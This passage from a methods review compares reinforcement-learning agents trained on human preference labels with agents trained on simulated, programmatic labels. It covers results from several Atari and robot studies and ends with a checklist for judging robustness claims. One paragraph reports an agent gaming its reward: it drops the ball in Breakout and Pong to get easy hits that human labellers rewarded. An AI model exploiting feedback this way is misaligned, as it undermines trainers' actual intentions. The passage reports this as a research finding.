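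The same researchers also used 5,500 human labels on each of seven Atari games. Agents trained on human labels usually did about as well as those trained on perfect labels or slightly worse, but there were exceptions in both directions. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert. In the racing game Enduro, it did better with human labels than an agent trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Each human result comes from a single run, while the results for the perfect trainer are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers also did the labelling for two of the robot tasks. Small differences could therefore be due to the labeller or to luck.

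Ibarz and colleagues came closer to comparing simulated and human trainers with the same error rate. They trained agents on nine Atari games using expert demonstrations and 6,800 preference labels, which came from either a program or people hired for the task. The people mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs. Random errors at those rates in the program's labels hardly affected agents' performance in most games. But agents trained on people's labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge than those trained on the program's labels.

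In Breakout and Pong, the people prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent learned to sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, people punished deaths, even though deaths don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. That game was also unusually sensitive to random errors, which may have contributed too. The study had only one human run per game and matched the error rate only roughly. It also used only one method with people, so it doesn't test how methods rank. Still, it shows that a person's error rate can be a poor guide to how much harm their labels do.

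A reversal appears in the results of Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*. They collected preference labels from about 100 paid workers with no experience of reinforcement learning, and discarded labels from workers who did badly on a set of pairs that experts had labelled. They used either these labels or error-free labels from a program to train two kinds of reward model, a simple network that scores each step separately and a transformer that takes other steps into account. Three algorithms, called IQL, CQL and TD3BC, then learned from recorded behaviour using the predicted rewards. The table gives average scores for nine sets of recordings of simulated walking and running robots, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert:

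| Algorithm | Program's labels, simple network | Program's labels, transformer | People's labels, simple network | People's labels, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |

For IQL and CQL, the two reward models ranked in the same order with the program's labels as with people's, but for TD3BC the order reversed. TD3BC did better with the simple network on seven of the nine sets of recordings when the labels came from the program, and better with the transformer on seven of the nine when they came from people. An experimenter who relied on the program would have picked a combination that scored 20 points lower with people's labels than the alternative.

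The simple network's rewards still worked well with IQL when the labels came from people, so those labels can't have been useless. TD3BC may be more sensitive to whatever was wrong with them. Each score is an average of only three runs, so the reversal might be partly luck. There was also no control with random errors, so it's unclear whether the people's errors or their different idea of good behaviour caused the reversal.

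*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a milder effect. Across seven robot data sets, one method averaged 78.6 with a program's labels and 75.5 with people's. The biggest drop was from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking task, about five standard errors when counting only variation between training runs. The study did not compare rival methods on people's labels. For the program's labels, two of the seven tasks have the same score and margin as each other, which may be a copying error.

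In smaller tests with people, methods have also ranked the same as they did with random errors. RIME still beat PEBBLE when five students taught a robot to do backflips, and the method by Cao and colleagues still beat an existing one with five volunteers, although on a different task from the simulation. Together these results suggest that large advantages often carry over to people. But there are too few results, and too many come from the researchers who designed the winning method, to estimate reliably how often this happens.

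### When a fixed-rate test is worth running

The first argument for fixed-rate tests is that they save time. At the 750 labels an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assume, a person needs about nine hours to provide the 6,800 labels for one training run. Testing a single method with three runs on each of their nine games would take about 245 hours. A program supplies the labels immediately, and anyone can repeat the test exactly.

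Fixed-rate tests also expose fragile methods, such as Control Sharing in Pac-Man, and help explain results with people. Ibarz and colleagues needed their tests of random errors to separate the effect of slips from the effect of people wanting something different from the game's score.

Relying on these tests can lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Agents score well if they average out or filter independent errors, but gain nothing from correcting for delayed feedback or learning where a trainer tends to go wrong. Researchers can also reject methods that would work with people, because errors concentrated on close comparisons can do much less harm than random ones, as with the small vision-language model in CartPole.

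More elaborate simulations can reduce these problems, but Krening and Feigh doubt that they can replace people. Different people respond differently to the same agent, so one oracle would not be enough. A program can also give advice that people would be unable or unlikely to give, and frustration is hard to simulate. These are good reasons to finish with a human experiment, but not to start with one. A fixed-rate test is useful for finding faults in a program and discarding methods that fail at low error rates. It provides weak evidence for choosing between methods that pass, and even weaker evidence for setting Ĉ.

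### Reading a claim of robustness

A reader can check a claim that a method copes with unreliable trainers by asking:

- Is the claim that advice helps, that one method beats another, that a method tolerates some error rate, or that a value of Ĉ is right? Does the experiment test that claim?
- Which reference policy or reward function decided what counted as an error?
- Were the errors random, or did they cluster, lean towards praise, arrive late or change over time?
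- Did every method get the same information about the trainer and equally careful tuning?
- Who were the people? In *LEMUR* (2026), the researchers themselves gave the human labels, 200 per trainer. They present this as a test of feasibility and not of how non-experts behave.
- What could the people see? Cao and colleagues displayed each clip's total reward above it, to help with close pairs. In some comparisons most volunteers still preferred the clip with the lower total, but the display may have brought other labels closer to the reward.
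- Did people judge recordings, or an agent that was learning from them?
- Did the researchers include an agent without a trainer and a matched-noise control?
- How many people took part, and does the margin of error treat each person, not each training run, as one observation?
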